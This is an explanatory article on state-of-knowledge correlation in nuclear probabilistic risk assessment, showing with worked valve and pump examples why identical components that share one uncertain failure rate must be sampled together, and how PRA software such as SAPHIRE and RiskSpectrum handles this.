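# State-of-knowledge correlation: when identical components share one uncertain failure rate

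## Failure rates, redundancy and two kinds of uncertainty

State-of-knowledge correlation is the dependence between estimates of failure probability that rest on the same data or judgment. The term is used in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method of listing the ways an accident can happen and estimating the frequency of each. Nuclear engineers use PRA to judge how safe a reactor is. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) guide *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) also calls it "epistemic correlation".

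Suppose a safety system has two identical pumps, and nobody knows exactly how often pumps of that kind fail. Both pumps share one unknown failure rate. An analyst who overlooks this correlation gives each pump its own unknown rate, so the calculation includes cases in which pump A's rate is high while pump B's is low. But if pumps of this kind fail more often than expected, both pumps have the higher rate. The calculation gives too little weight to these cases, in which both pumps are most likely to fail together, so the average probability of losing both comes out too low. Apostolakis and Kaplan described the problem in 1981, using valves instead of pumps.

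### From one pump to a reactor

A PRA builds up from small failures to large ones. For example, a cooling system might have two motor-driven pumps, A and B, either of which can deliver all the water the reactor needs. Engineers call this spare capacity redundancy. Both pumps get their electricity from one switchboard.

The analyst draws a fault tree, a diagram that uses AND and OR logic to show which failures combine to cause a system failure. The top event is "no cooling water". The basic events at the bottom are single failures, such as "pump A fails to start". The analyst uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to make the system fail. This system has two minimal cut sets. One is failure of the switchboard, and the other is failure of both pump A and pump B. Failure of all three would also stop the water, but that combination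 is not minimal because failure of the switchboard is enough by itself.

Suppose each pump fails 3 times in 1,000 demands and the switchboard 10 times in a million. If the pump failures are independent, the analyst multiplies 0.003 by 0.003 and gets 9 in a million for the pair. Adding the switchboard gives about 19 in a million for the system. Adding is a good approximation when the events are rare. State-of-knowledge correlation causes a problem in the multiplication but, as far as the average is concerned, not in the addition.

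The same method applies to a whole plant. *Dealing with Uncertainties in Nuclear Safety Analyses* (Apostol and Leca, 2011) describes an analysis that starts from initiating events, such as a pipe break that drains coolant from the reactor, and uses event trees to trace which safety systems then work and which fail. The frequencies of all the accident scenarios add up to the core damage frequency, the estimated number of core damage accidents per year at the plant. If the pipe break happened once in 1,000 years and only the two-pump system could prevent core damage, the break would contribute about 2 in 100 million per year.

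### Where a failure rate comes from

For most basic events, analysts get a figure such as 3 in 1,000 from a simple probability model with one or two parameters. For a pump that has to keep running, the model uses a constant failure rate, λ, in failures per hour. The probability that the pump fails during a mission of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. At a rate of 1 failure in 100,000 hours, the pump has about an 8 in 100,000 chance of failing during an eight-hour mission. For a pump that has to start, the model uses a fixed probability of failure per demand.

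Analysts estimate these failure modes separately. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), an Idaho National Laboratory review of motor-driven pumps at US commercial reactors, distinguishes three modes for standby pumps: failure to start, failure to run during the first hour, and failure to run after the first hour.

Reliable pumps fail too seldom for a plant to estimate a pump's failure rate from that pump's record alone, so analysts pool records. Ma used failure reports from across the US industry for 1998 to 2022, though to follow trends rather than to supply values for PRAs. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* provides industry-wide input values, and its 2020 update rests mostly on records from 2006 to 2020. Pooling is sensible, but it also creates the correlation. EPRI explains that what analysts know about one pump in an emergency cooling system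 is typically what they know about all "similar" pumps. The plant model then uses a single estimate for every basic event that represents a given pump failure mode.

Even a large pool leaves the rate uncertain, because failures are few and it is not always obvious what counts as one. A maintenance record may not show whether the fault would have stopped the component from doing its job in an accident, as Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a report of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Up to the 2015 update, the pump studies also counted degraded conditions that would probably have become failures within a 24-hour mission. Since the 2016 update they have counted only outright failures, and the same maintenance records can yield different counts under the two rules.

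For these reasons an analyst expresses a failure rate as a probability distribution, which shows how strongly the evidence supports each possible value. The analyst usually starts with a distribution based on generic data, then uses Bayesian updating to incorporate the plant's own records. Where data are very sparse, experts supply the distribution from judgment.

### The lognormal distribution and the error factor

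Apostol and Leca use the lognormal distribution for their inputs, as is common throughout reliability work. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. This suits failure rates, which cannot be negative and which people tend to know to within a factor, such as three or ten.

Analysts express that factor precisely as the error factor, which is the 95th percentile of the distribution divided by its median. EPRI calls it the range factor. The true value has a 90% probability of lying between the median divided by the error factor and the median multiplied by it. So if the median rate is 1 in 100,000 hours and the error factor is 10, the analyst assigns 90% probability to a rate between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 hours.

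The mean of a lognormal is higher than its median, because the values far above the median pull the average up. The formula is

mean = median × exp(½ (ln EF / 1.645)²),

where EF is the error factor and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the middle of a bell curve and its 95th percentile. With an error factor of 3 the mean is 1.25 times the median. With an error factor of 10 it is about 2.7 times the median, so the rate in the example has a mean of 2.7 in 100,000 hours. A mean of this kind sits well into the upper half of the distribution, and it depends heavily on how wide the analyst has made it.

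The width of a failure rate's uncertainty distribution is often a matter of convention. Apostol and Leca worked with a generic reliability database of 2,087 records at Romania's Institute for Nuclear Research. The database had no error factors, so they wrote a program to fill them in from the other information in each record. They gave events that had not been broken down further an error factor of 10, and settled on 5 for common cause failures at the Cernavoda plant in discussion with the responsible analyst. EPRI notes that the effect of state-of-knowledge correlation grows with the width of the distribution, so a conventional error factor partly determines how large the effect appears.

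### Carrying the uncertainty through the model

An analyst can calculate a plant result from uncertain inputs in two ways. The quicker way is to run the model once with each input set to its mean, which gives a point estimate. The other is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer draws one value for each uncertain parameter from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results is the propagated mean, and their spread shows how uncertain the plant result is.

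If every basic event had its own separate data, the point estimate and the propagated mean would agree. Drouin and colleagues call this the ideal situation and say that practice generally falls short of it. When two pumps in one cut set share a pooled estimate, the propagated mean is higher than the point estimate, provided that the computer draws one rate in each trial and uses it for both pumps. If it draws a separate rate for each pump, the average converges to the point estimate, which is too low, even after thousands of trials.

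### Chance and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty are involved here. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation that remains even when the failure rate is known. Knowing that a pump fails to start exactly 3 times in 1,000 would not tell an analyst whether it will start tonight. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, here from not knowing whether the rate is 1, 3 or 10 in 1,000. According to Apostol and Leca, further study can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but nothing can reduce aleatory uncertainty.

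Drouin and colleagues divide epistemic uncertainty further, into uncertainty about parameters such as λ, about the choice of model, and about whatever the analysis leaves out. They treat state-of-knowledge correlation as part of parameter uncertainty. They concede that parameter and model uncertainty are not clearly separate, since changing a parameter's value can amount to changing the model slightly.

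Failures of redundant components can be independent with respect to one kind of uncertainty but not the other. Suppose a type of pump fails either 1 time in 1,000 demands or 1 time in 100, and the two rates are equally likely on the available evidence. Given either rate, pumps A and B fail independently, like two tosses of the same biased coin. Before any test, the probability that pump B fails on its next demand is the average of the two rates, 0.55%.

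If pump A fails, the probability that the high rate is the true one rises from 50% to about 91%, because a failure is ten times as likely under the high rate as under the low one. The probability that pump B fails on its next demand therefore rises to about 0.92%. Pump A's failure is evidence about the type of pump that both are, so it changes the estimate for pump B without physically affecting it. The two may stand in different buildings and share no parts. Multiplying 0.55% by 0.55% to find the probability that both fail ignores this evidence.

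### Three reasons why redundant pumps fail together

State-of-knowledge correlation is easy to confuse with two other things that defeat redundancy, partly because all three make the probability of a double failure higher than the product of the individual failure probabilities.

One is a shared support system, such as the switchboard in the example or the cooling for a room that houses both pumps. The analyst can see the connection on the plant drawings and puts it in the fault tree as a basic event that disables both pumps. The logic of the tree then accounts for the connection, and the switchboard appears as a cut set of its own.

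Common cause failure is the failure of several components from one physical or human cause. For example, a mechanic might fit the wrong seal to pump A on Monday and to pump B on Tuesday, so that both leak when the reactor needs them, even though the drawings show no connection between the pumps. Analysts account for this by adding a basic event, "both pumps fail from a common cause", with its own probability. This event is also a cut set by itself.

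State-of-knowledge correlation adds no such event, so the fault tree and its cut sets stay the same. However, the calculated mean for a cut set containing both pumps goes up, and the uncertainty around it typically widens.

The state-of-knowledge correlation is separate from the physical links between the pumps. If the analyst learned the exact failure rate, the correlation would disappear, because the two estimates would no longer share an unknown. The switchboard could still fail, and the mechanic could still fit two wrong seals. If the plant instead moved pump B to another building with its own switchboard and maintenance crew, most of the physical links would be removed, but the correlation would remain because both estimates would still come from the same pooled records.

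So a correction for one cannot replace a correction for another. Drouin and colleagues say this explicitly about common cause failure and state-of-knowledge correlation, and want both in the model. The two also cover different sets of equipment. In the NRC's own plant models, the most common approach limits a common cause group to redundant components within one system. A state-of-knowledge group can include the same failure mode of every pump of a given type in the plant, including pumps that already belong to a common cause group. If a cut set pairs a pump in one system with a pump of the same type in another, the usual grouping gives it no common cause term, even though the two failure probabilities may come from the same database entry.

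EPRI's guide notes that common cause terms in many cases mirror the state-of-knowledge effect and tend to add more to the mean result than the state-of-knowledge correction would. If the common cause term for two pumps is large, leaving out the correction may make little difference to the total, and an analyst with limited time could reasonably attend to the common cause term first. But the mean for the cut set in which both pumps fail independently is still too low without the correction, and where a model has no common cause term to dominate the total, the total reflects the full effect of the omission.

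## Two valves in parallel: how the error was identified in 1981

George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described the error in "Pitfalls in risk calculations", a 1981 article in *Reliability Engineering*. By then analysts had been assigning probability distributions to failure rates and sampling from them for several years, most prominently in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), the first large PRA of nuclear power plants. Apostolakis and Kaplan asked how to sample when a system contains two components of the same kind.

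Drouin and colleagues work through the argument for two motor-operated valves in parallel, using data from the 1981 paper. Each valve is in its own pipe and water can flow through either, so the system fails only if both valves fail to open. No physical cause links the two failures, but the analyst uses the same records to estimate the probability of each.

### The missing variance

Suppose this type of valve has only two possible failure probabilities, like the pumps in the earlier example: 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, each equally likely. An analyst who treats the rates of valves A and B as separate unknowns averages over four combinations. If both rates are low, the probability of a double failure is 1 in a million. If one is low and the other high, which can happen in two ways, it is 10 in a million. If both are high, it is 100 in a million. The average of the four is about 30 in a million.

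The mixed combinations cannot occur, because the valves are of one type and share one failure rate. That leaves only 1 in a million and 100 in a million, which average about 50 in a million. Removing the mixed cases puts more weight on both extremes, but the average rises because the high extreme is much further from the middle than the low one.

The same thing happens with any distribution. Let X be the unknown probability that a valve of this type fails to open. If the analyst knew that X had the value x, the valves would fail independently, and both would fail with probability x². Since the analyst does not know X, the right answer is the average of x² over all the values that X might have. Mathematicians write this as E(X²), where E stands for the average, or expected value. The variance of X, which measures its spread, is

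σ² = E(X²) − [E(X)]²,

and rearranging gives the mean probability that both valves fail:

E(X²) = [E(X)]² + σ².

Now suppose the analyst treats the valves as having separate unknowns, X_A and X_B, with the same distribution but no connection between them. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

E(X_A X_B) = E(X_A) × E(X_B) = [E(X)]².

The variance term is missing. Because a variance is never negative, leaving it out makes the mean too low unless the analyst knows the failure probability exactly, in which case the error is zero. Deng (2018) relates this to Jensen's inequality, a general theorem that the average value of an upward-curving function, such as a square, is at least as large as the function's value at the average.

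Dividing the correct mean by the incorrect one gives 1 + (σ/E(X))². The size of the error therefore depends on how wide the uncertainty is relative to the mean, not on how reliable the valves are. If the valves were ten times as reliable but their failure rate was still uncertain by the same factor, the incorrect mean would be too low by the same factor as before.

The missing variance also explains why sampling separate rates only reproduces the point estimate. For two valves, both methods compute [E(X)]². Deng says analysts often observe this agreement.

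### The figures from the 1981 paper

The data that Drouin and colleagues take from Apostolakis and Kaplan consist of three averages:

- E(X) = 1.5 × 10⁻³
- E(X²) = 6.0 × 10⁻⁶
- E(X⁴) = 1.6 × 10⁻⁹

A valve of this type therefore fails to open about 1.5 times in 1,000 on average. Squaring that figure gives 2.25 in a million for a double failure. The correct mean is 6.0 in a million, which is 2.7 times as high. The difference, 3.75 in a million, is the variance of X, so more than 60% of the correct mean comes from the analyst's uncertainty about how likely the valves are to fail.

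Using separate rates also understates the uncertainty about the system result. Let T be the probability that both valves fail. With one shared rate, T = X² and its variance is E(X⁴) − [E(X²)]². With separate rates, T = X_A X_B and its variance is [E(X²)]² − [E(X)]⁴.

| Probability that both valves fail | One shared rate | Separate rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
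| Variance | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50.6 |
| Standard deviation | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.1 |

The factor of 50 makes the error look larger than it is because variance is in squared units. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the mean and is too low by a factor of about 7.

The three averages are very close to those of a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1.5 in 1,000 and an error factor of 5. With that distribution, the 95th percentile for a double failure is about 22 in a million if the valves share a rate and about 8 in a million if they do not. The 5th percentile is lower with a shared rate, about 0.03 in a million compared with 0.09, because if valves of this type are better than expected, both valves are better. The median is about 0.9 in a million either way, so reporting only medians would hide the error.

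Drouin and colleagues rightly limit their claim that a shared rate gives the larger variance to "typical evaluations". If an analyst were 90% sure that a component always fails and 10% sure that it never does, separate rates would give the larger variance, although still the lower mean. But distributions for real failure rates have most of their probability at low values, with a long tail of high ones. For distributions of that shape, sampling the rates separately makes the result look more certain than it is.

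### Learning from the first failure

As with the two pumps earlier, the same arithmetic can be read as a description of what an analyst learns. The probability that valve B fails, given that valve A has failed, is the probability that both fail divided by the probability that A fails:

E(X²) / E(X) = (6.0 × 10⁻⁶) / (1.5 × 10⁻³) = 4.0 × 10⁻³.

Before the demand, the analyst expects valve B to fail 1.5 times in 1,000. After seeing valve A fail, the analyst should raise that to 4 in 1,000. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the correct 6 in a million.

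If valve A opens properly, the estimated chance that valve B fails drops only slightly, from 1.500 to about 1.496 in 1,000, because success was expected and so provides little information. The revised estimates for success and failure of valve A, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, average exactly 1.5 in 1,000.

On this reading, an analyst can quickly test for the correlation by asking whether a report that valve A had failed would lead them to revise the figure for valve B. The test works even when the valves have separate power supplies, control circuits and rooms.

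How far one failure should raise the estimate depends on how much the analyst already knows. In the gamma distribution, another standard choice for failure rates, the width depends on a shape parameter, α, which behaves roughly like the number of failures already on record. A further failure multiplies the expected rate by 1 + 1/α, so it raises the estimate by 1% if 100 failures are on record and by 10% if there are 10. The 1981 figures, in which one failure multiplies the estimate by 2.7, correspond to an α of 0.6, or less than one recorded failure.

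Pooling records from the whole industry often does not solve the problem, because a pool usually mixes plants whose valves differ. An analyst may know the industry average very well and still not know how far above or below it the valves at one plant fall. The distribution for that plant's failure rate then stays wide however many failures the pool contains.

### More components and wider uncertainty

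With n identical components in a cut set, the correct mean is E(Xⁿ), but separate sampling gives [E(X)]ⁿ. Drouin and colleagues point out that the gap is particularly large when a cut set contains more than two correlated events or when the distribution is wide.

For a lognormal distribution there is an exact formula for the gap. Let s be the standard deviation of the logarithm of X, which is ln(EF)/1.645, where EF is the error factor. If m is the median, then

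E(Xⁿ) = mⁿ exp(n²s²/2) and [E(X)]ⁿ = mⁿ exp(ns²/2).

The median cancels when one is divided by the other, and the correct mean is higher than the incorrect one by a factor of

exp(n(n − 1)s²/2).

| Error factor | s | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 7.1 | 360 |

The jump in the multiplier from two components to three also makes sense if each failure is treated as evidence that the shared failure rate is high. With a lognormal distribution, every failure multiplies the expected probability of the next by exp(s²), which is 2.6 when the error factor is 5. If the first valve's failure probability is 1.5 in 1,000, the second's is about 3.9 in 1,000 once the first has failed, and the third's is about 10 in 1,000 once both have. The second valve contributes one factor of 2.6 to the multiplier and the third contributes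 two more, for a total of 2.6 cubed, or about 18. A third identical valve therefore adds much less protection than the point estimate suggests, because it matters only when the other two have already failed.

These multipliers apply to a single cut set, not to the whole plant. If cut sets with a multiplier of M make up a fraction f of the point estimate of total risk, the correction raises the total by f × (M − 1). For pairs of components with an error factor of 3, the total rises by 10% when f is about 18%. With an error factor of 10, an f of 1.6% is enough. EPRI's own calculations gave similar thresholds of about 18% and about 2%. The two differ more at an error factor of 5, where the formula gives 6% and EPRI gives about 8%. For three components with an error factor of 3, the formula gives just under 4% and EPRI about 3%.

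The 360 in the corner of the table needs more caution than the other entries. With an error factor of 10, half of the mean for a triple failure comes from values of X more than 357 times the median. The lognormal distribution gives such values a probability of about 1 in 75,000. No one can confirm or rule out a tail that thin from maintenance records. If the median were above about 3 in 1,000, these values would exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, so the formula would no longer apply.

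For two components, the correct mean depends only on the mean and variance of X, so any distributions that share those values give the same answer. For three components, it also depends on the shape of the tail. When matched to the mean and variance of the 1981 data, a lognormal distribution gives a multiplier of about 19 for three valves, and a gamma distribution gives about 12. Both are far above 1, so an analyst could be confident that the uncorrected figure is much too low but still be unsure of the corrected one.

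### Identical components in the Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study's account of its data does not establish that the study made the error identified in the 1981 paper. In the NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the study team describes what it calls a random variable approach. For each failure rate, the team assessed a range that it judged 90% likely to contain the value, then fitted a lognormal distribution to the range. It drew on handbooks, military and NASA data, general industrial experience and reports from nuclear plants, including 303 failures at 17 reactors that had operated throughout 1972.

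Two features of this approach made the error possible. The team generally classified components only by generic type, so components of the same type would share one range. The ranges were also wide, generally spanning one to two powers of ten (error factors of about 3 to 10).

A Monte Carlo program called SAMPLE then carried the distributions through the fault trees. It matters whether two identical valves received the same value or separate values in each trial. The NRC appendix's general discussion of data leaves this open and refers to a separate appendix on quantification for the calculations. Apostolakis, looking back as chairman of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability & Risk Assessment Subcommittee* (2008), did not settle it either. He said only that analysts had handled parameter uncertainty "one way or another" ever since the study.

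The right way to sample also depends on what the ranges meant. The team wanted results that applied to a population of 100 reactors, so it intended the ranges to cover differences between plants as well as imprecise data. If a range describes differences between plants, each trial represents one plant, and two identical valves there should receive the same value. If it describes differences between individual valves at the same plant, they should receive separate values. If it combines both kinds of difference with lack of knowledge, the two values should be partly correlated.

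The study's figures for emergency diesel generators show the size of the error. The team put the probability that a diesel fails to start at between 1 and 10 in 100 demands. The lognormal distribution with that range has a mean of about 4%. The estimated probability that two diesels both fail to start is about 1.6 in 1,000 if the failure rate is sampled separately for each, and about 2.7 in 1,000 if they share one rate. For diesels that start but then fail to keep running, the range spanned a factor of 100 instead of 10, from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100 per hour, and sharing one rate multiplies the estimate for a pair by about 7.

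The team said it needed results accurate only to about a factor of ten. By that standard, a factor of 1.6 is minor and even a factor of 7 is tolerable. But with three identical components and the widest ranges, the multiplier would be 360, so even an analysis with this standard cannot safely ignore the correlation in every cut set.

At the 2008 meeting, Apostolakis himself said he was content for analysts to assume independence when calculating importance measures, which rank components by how much they matter to a plant's risk. He reasoned that the thresholds for treating a component as important were already very cautious. But he urged the industry not to use that exception to dismiss the correlation in general.

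### When one failure is enough

The direction of the error depends on the logic of the system. Suppose the two valves are in the same pipe, one after the other, and both have to open for water to flow. Now either failure is enough to stop the water, so the fault tree has an OR where the parallel arrangement had an AND. At a given failure probability x, at least one valve fails with probability 2x − x². The average is

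2E(X) − E(X²) with one shared rate, and

2E(X) − [E(X)]² with separate rates.

E(X²) is the larger of the two subtracted terms, so this time separate sampling gives a mean that is too high. Both methods give the same expected number of valve failures, which is 3 per 1,000 system demands with the 1981 figures. With a shared rate, the failures coincide more often, so at least one valve fails on fewer demands.

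The effect is tiny when failures are rare. With the 1981 figures, the mean probability that the water is blocked is 2.994 in 1,000 with a shared rate and 2.998 in 1,000 with separate rates. The difference is again the variance, 3.75 in a million, but it is only about 0.1% of the total here, while it was most of the total for the parallel valves. Analysts usually add the probabilities of rare events and ignore the overlap, which removes the difference completely.

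The correlation can matter a lot when failure probabilities are large. Suppose two components each have a failure probability of either 10% or 90%, and both values are equally likely. The average probability that at least one component fails is 59% if they share the same unknown value, but 75% if an analyst treats the values as independent.

Whether the logic is AND or OR depends on what the system is supposed to do as well as on how the pipes are arranged. When two valves in a single pipe have to open, the failure of either one blocks the flow, so the logic is OR. If the same valves have to stay shut to hold back pressure, the barrier is lost only when both fail, and the logic is AND.

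A correct mean does not guarantee a correct spread. Drouin and colleagues warn that an analyst can understate the uncertainty even if the correlated events never appear in the same cut set. If two cut sets each consist of a single valve failure, the sum of their probabilities has a mean of 2E(X) whether the analyst samples one rate for both valves or a separate rate for each. But the variance of the sum is 4σ² with a shared rate and 2σ² with separate rates. The variance is smaller with separate rates because a high value for one valve is often partly offset by a low value for the other, which cannot happen when both valves have the same rate.

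If n cut sets of equal weight each contain one valve of the same type, separate sampling understates the standard deviation of the total by a factor of √n. With 16 such cut sets, the mean would be right but the standard deviation would be a quarter of its correct value.

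## How fault-tree software samples a shared failure rate

Giving identical components the same failure rate within each Monte Carlo trial is easy to program, but the program needs a list of the components that share a rate, which only the analyst can supply.

### Two procedures for one cut set

In an example cut set, motor-driven pumps A and B both fail while running during a 24-hour mission. The analyst has one distribution for the failure rate λ of this type of pump.

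| Step | Separate rates (wrong) | One shared rate (right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw a rate for pump A | Draw a rate for the pump type |
| 2 | Draw another rate for pump B | Give the same rate to both pumps |
| 3 | Convert each rate to a failure probability, 1 − e^(−24λ) | Do the same |
| 4 | Multiply the two probabilities and record the product | Do the same |
| 5 | Repeat thousands of times and average the products | Do the same |

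The procedures differ only in step 2. Suppose the program draws two rates, 2 failures in 100,000 hours and 1 in a million hours. Over 24 hours these give failure probabilities of 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. In the wrong procedure, the program assigns one rate to each pump and multiplies the two probabilities to get 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. In the right procedure, it uses each rate for both pumps in a separate trial, and the products are 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Their average is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, ten times the wrong answer. Over thousands of trials, the ratio of the two procedures' averages approaches a value that depends on the width of the distribution.

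In a full model, the shared draw applies to every pump of the type in every cut set.

### Correlated sampling in the 1980s

In the 1980s the NRC paid for a full PRA of the LaSalle nuclear station in Illinois, under the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program (RMIEP). Statisticians at Sandia National Laboratories first tried an approach without sampling. Easterling, Spencer and Diegert (1985), in *Estimation, Uncertainty Analysis, and Sensitivity Analysis*, calculated confidence bounds for an accident sequence at another plant, Arkansas Nuclear One. They labelled each basic event with a "population type", shared by all events with the same data source, and divided the data among those events. If two events relied on data showing 2.2 failures in 667 demands, each got 1.1 failures in about 333 demands. This avoided counting the same record twice, but it treated the two estimates as independent.

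Three years later, in *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bohn, Wheeler and Parry (1988) reviewed the available methods for LaSalle and recommended sampling, partly because it could directly show the effect of correlation between components of the same generic type. They found correlation awkward to include in a rival method that replaces each distribution with a short list of values.

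The procedure used two programs. The first performed Latin hypercube sampling, a variant of Monte Carlo that covers each distribution more evenly. For 1,000 trials, it divides a distribution into 1,000 equally probable slices and draws one value from each. It then shuffles the values and writes them into a table with one row per trial and one column per basic event. The second program, TEMAC (Top Event Matrix Analysis Code), read the table and calculated the accident frequency for each row.

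The table therefore already contained the correlation when TEMAC read it. If two pumps shared a rate, their columns held the same value in every row. The sampling program could also produce weaker correlations, but Bohn and colleagues recommended full correlation for components with the same generic category and failure mode.

An accident sequence with four cut sets illustrates the effect of sharing a failure rate. Two components come from group a and two from group b, and the cut sets are a₁a₂, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and b₁b₂. With one failure probability per group, the total is a² + 2ab + b². Sharing raises the means of a² and b² but does not change the mean of 2ab, because the two groups rely on different data. If all the components have the same mean and an error factor of 5, sharing multiplies the means of a² and b² by 2.6. These terms make up half of the original total, so the total rises by a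 factor of 1.8.

### Correlation classes in SAPHIRE

Idaho National Laboratory develops SAPHIRE, the NRC's main PRA program. In SAPHIRE, the analyst marks a shared failure rate by giving basic events the same correlation class, which in version 7 is a label of up to four characters (Smith, Knudsen et al., 2009, *SAPHIRE Basics*). A blank label means that an event shares its data with no other event, so if the analyst leaves the field blank for components that share a rate, SAPHIRE wrongly samples their rates independently.

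Smith, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*, describe the sampling. In each trial SAPHIRE draws one value and assigns it to every event in the class, then draws a new value for the next trial. They suggest forming classes in these steps:

- Group the basic events by component type, such as motor-driven pumps.
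- Divide each group by failure mode, such as failure to start and failure to run.
- Divide the events that depend on running time by the length of the mission, such as 6 hours or 720 hours.

The last step is necessary because the members of a class receive the same probability, and a pump is more likely to fail in 720 hours than in 6. But it leaves out part of the correlation, because a pump with a 6-hour mission and one with a 24-hour mission still share the unknown rate λ. When failures are rare, the probability that both fail is close to 6λ × 24λ, or 144λ², and its mean depends on E(λ²) just as it does for two pumps with equal missions. Putting the two pumps in separate classes makes the mean too low by the same factor as ignoring the correlation between two identical events.

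The technical reference's section on correlation classes assumes that all members of a class have the same distribution, and does not specify what happens when they don't. Smith and colleagues advise separating components with different estimates, such as service water pumps and residual heat removal pumps.

An analyst who ignores that advice needs to find out which rule the program uses, because the results differ widely. Suppose two pumps have mean failure probabilities of 3.3 in 1,000 and 1.1 in 1,000, both with an error factor of 3. The table shows the mean probability of a double failure under each of four rules.

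| Sampling rule | Mean probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| Separate draws | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The same percentile of each pump's own distribution | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The first pump's value copied to the second | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The second pump's value copied to the first | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

Using the same percentile is the reasonable way to represent full correlation here, because each pump keeps its own mean. Easterling and colleagues treated a pair with these estimates in an equivalent way, as one unknown rate that applies in full to one event and at a third of its value to the other. Copying a value overrides one pump's estimate, and in the last row the "correlated" mean is lower than the uncorrelated one. The analyst can find out which rule the software uses by running a test model with a single cut set and comparing the result with these four figures.

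### Sampling events or sampling parameters

RiskSpectrum, a commercial PRA program, offers a choice between event sampling and parameter sampling. Event sampling draws a separate value for each basic event. Parameter sampling draws a value for each parameter, such as the failure rate of motor-driven pumps, and uses it for every basic event that depends on that parameter. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng, 2018) gives event sampling in RiskSpectrum as an example of sampling without the state-of-knowledge correlation.

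Parameter sampling is the better design for this purpose because it samples the uncertain rate itself. Two pumps with different mission times can refer to the same λ and still have different failure probabilities, which avoids the problem with mission times in SAPHIRE's classes. The analyst still has to link the events to one parameter. If the analyst enters the same distribution as separate parameters for pumps A and B, the program will draw two rates.

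### Finding the events that share data

Before running either program, the analyst has to trace each basic event to its data source and find which events share one. This is a lot of work in a large model. *What Have We Done Lately?*, by Wood, Knudsen and Kvarfordt, reports that a SAPHIRE project can hold up to 200,000 basic events and gates.

SAPHIRE's template events let an analyst enter shared data once. In an example from *Advanced SAPHIRE* (Smith, Knudsen and Wood, 2009), 15 valve events use one entry for a motor-operated valve. This guarantees that the events have the same distribution, but SAPHIRE can still draw a separate value for each. The manual's description of templates does not mention the correlation class, so the analyst should check that field for each event.

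The calculation still runs if a label is missing or mistyped. An analyst can check for this by comparing the propagated mean with the point estimate for a cut set that contains two components of the same type. If they are almost equal even though the error factor is large, the program has probably drawn separate rates for the two components. The same comparison for the whole plant is less informative, because the two totals can also agree when the affected cut sets contribute little.

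The data format in the *Technical Elements Documentation* of OpenPRA, an open-source project, requires analysts to record in the model's documentation whether they considered the correlation. Optional entries list the correlated parameters and give a justification if the correlation was not considered. Another entry records the method, with options that include a common random seed, an explicit correlation matrix and parameter grouping. A reviewer could then see from the file whether the analyst had left the correlation out on purpose.

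### Cut sets lost before sampling starts

A large fault tree can have too many cut sets to keep, so programs discard those below a cutoff, a step called truncation. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-On Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Technical Reference* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2006) explains that SAPHIRE truncates before it samples. The program compares each cut set with the cutoff using fixed values for the basic events, normally their means. The resulting point estimate is too low for a cut set with correlated events, and grouping those events correctly does not restore the cut set once it has been discarded.

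Suppose an initiating event happens once in 100 years and causes core damage if two identical pumps both fail. Each pump has a mean failure probability of 3 in 10,000 with an error factor of 10, and the cutoff is 10⁻⁹ per year. The point estimate for the cut set is

0.01 × 0.0003 × 0.0003 = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year,

so the program discards it. But with an error factor of 10 the correct mean for a pair is 7.1 times the point estimate, or 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ per year. This is more than six times the cutoff. Running more trials will not bring the cut set back.

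Losing one cut set of this size would not matter at a plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year, but a hundred would add up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or about 6% of that total. An analyst who tested the cutoff only on point estimates could miss the loss, because the hundred cut sets would appear to contribute less than 1%.

The analyst could lower the cutoff, but would have to divide it by the full multiplier. For pairs with an error factor of 10, the cutoff would be 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. For three components with the same error factor, the multiplier is 360, so the cutoff would be about 3 × 10⁻¹², and the number of cut sets might become unmanageable.

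Bohn and colleagues suggested a second screening that treats the group as a single component. The analyst replaces aⁿ with a in every cut set, so in their example with four cut sets, a² + 2ab + b² becomes a + 2ab + b. Cut sets that pass this screening go into the full uncertainty analysis in their original form. They thought this screening was most important for cut sets with more than two components from one group and for components with very uncertain failure rates.

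In the example with two pumps, the screening value is 0.01 × 0.0003 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is well above the cutoff, so the cut set is kept. The method never drops a cut set whose correlated mean is above the cutoff, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and aⁿ therefore cannot exceed a. But the screening value here is about 470 times the correct mean, so the analyst would also keep many negligible cut sets. If the initiating event happened once in 100,000 years, the cut set would still pass with a screening value of 3 × 10⁻⁹, although its correct mean would be only 6.4 × 10⁻¹².

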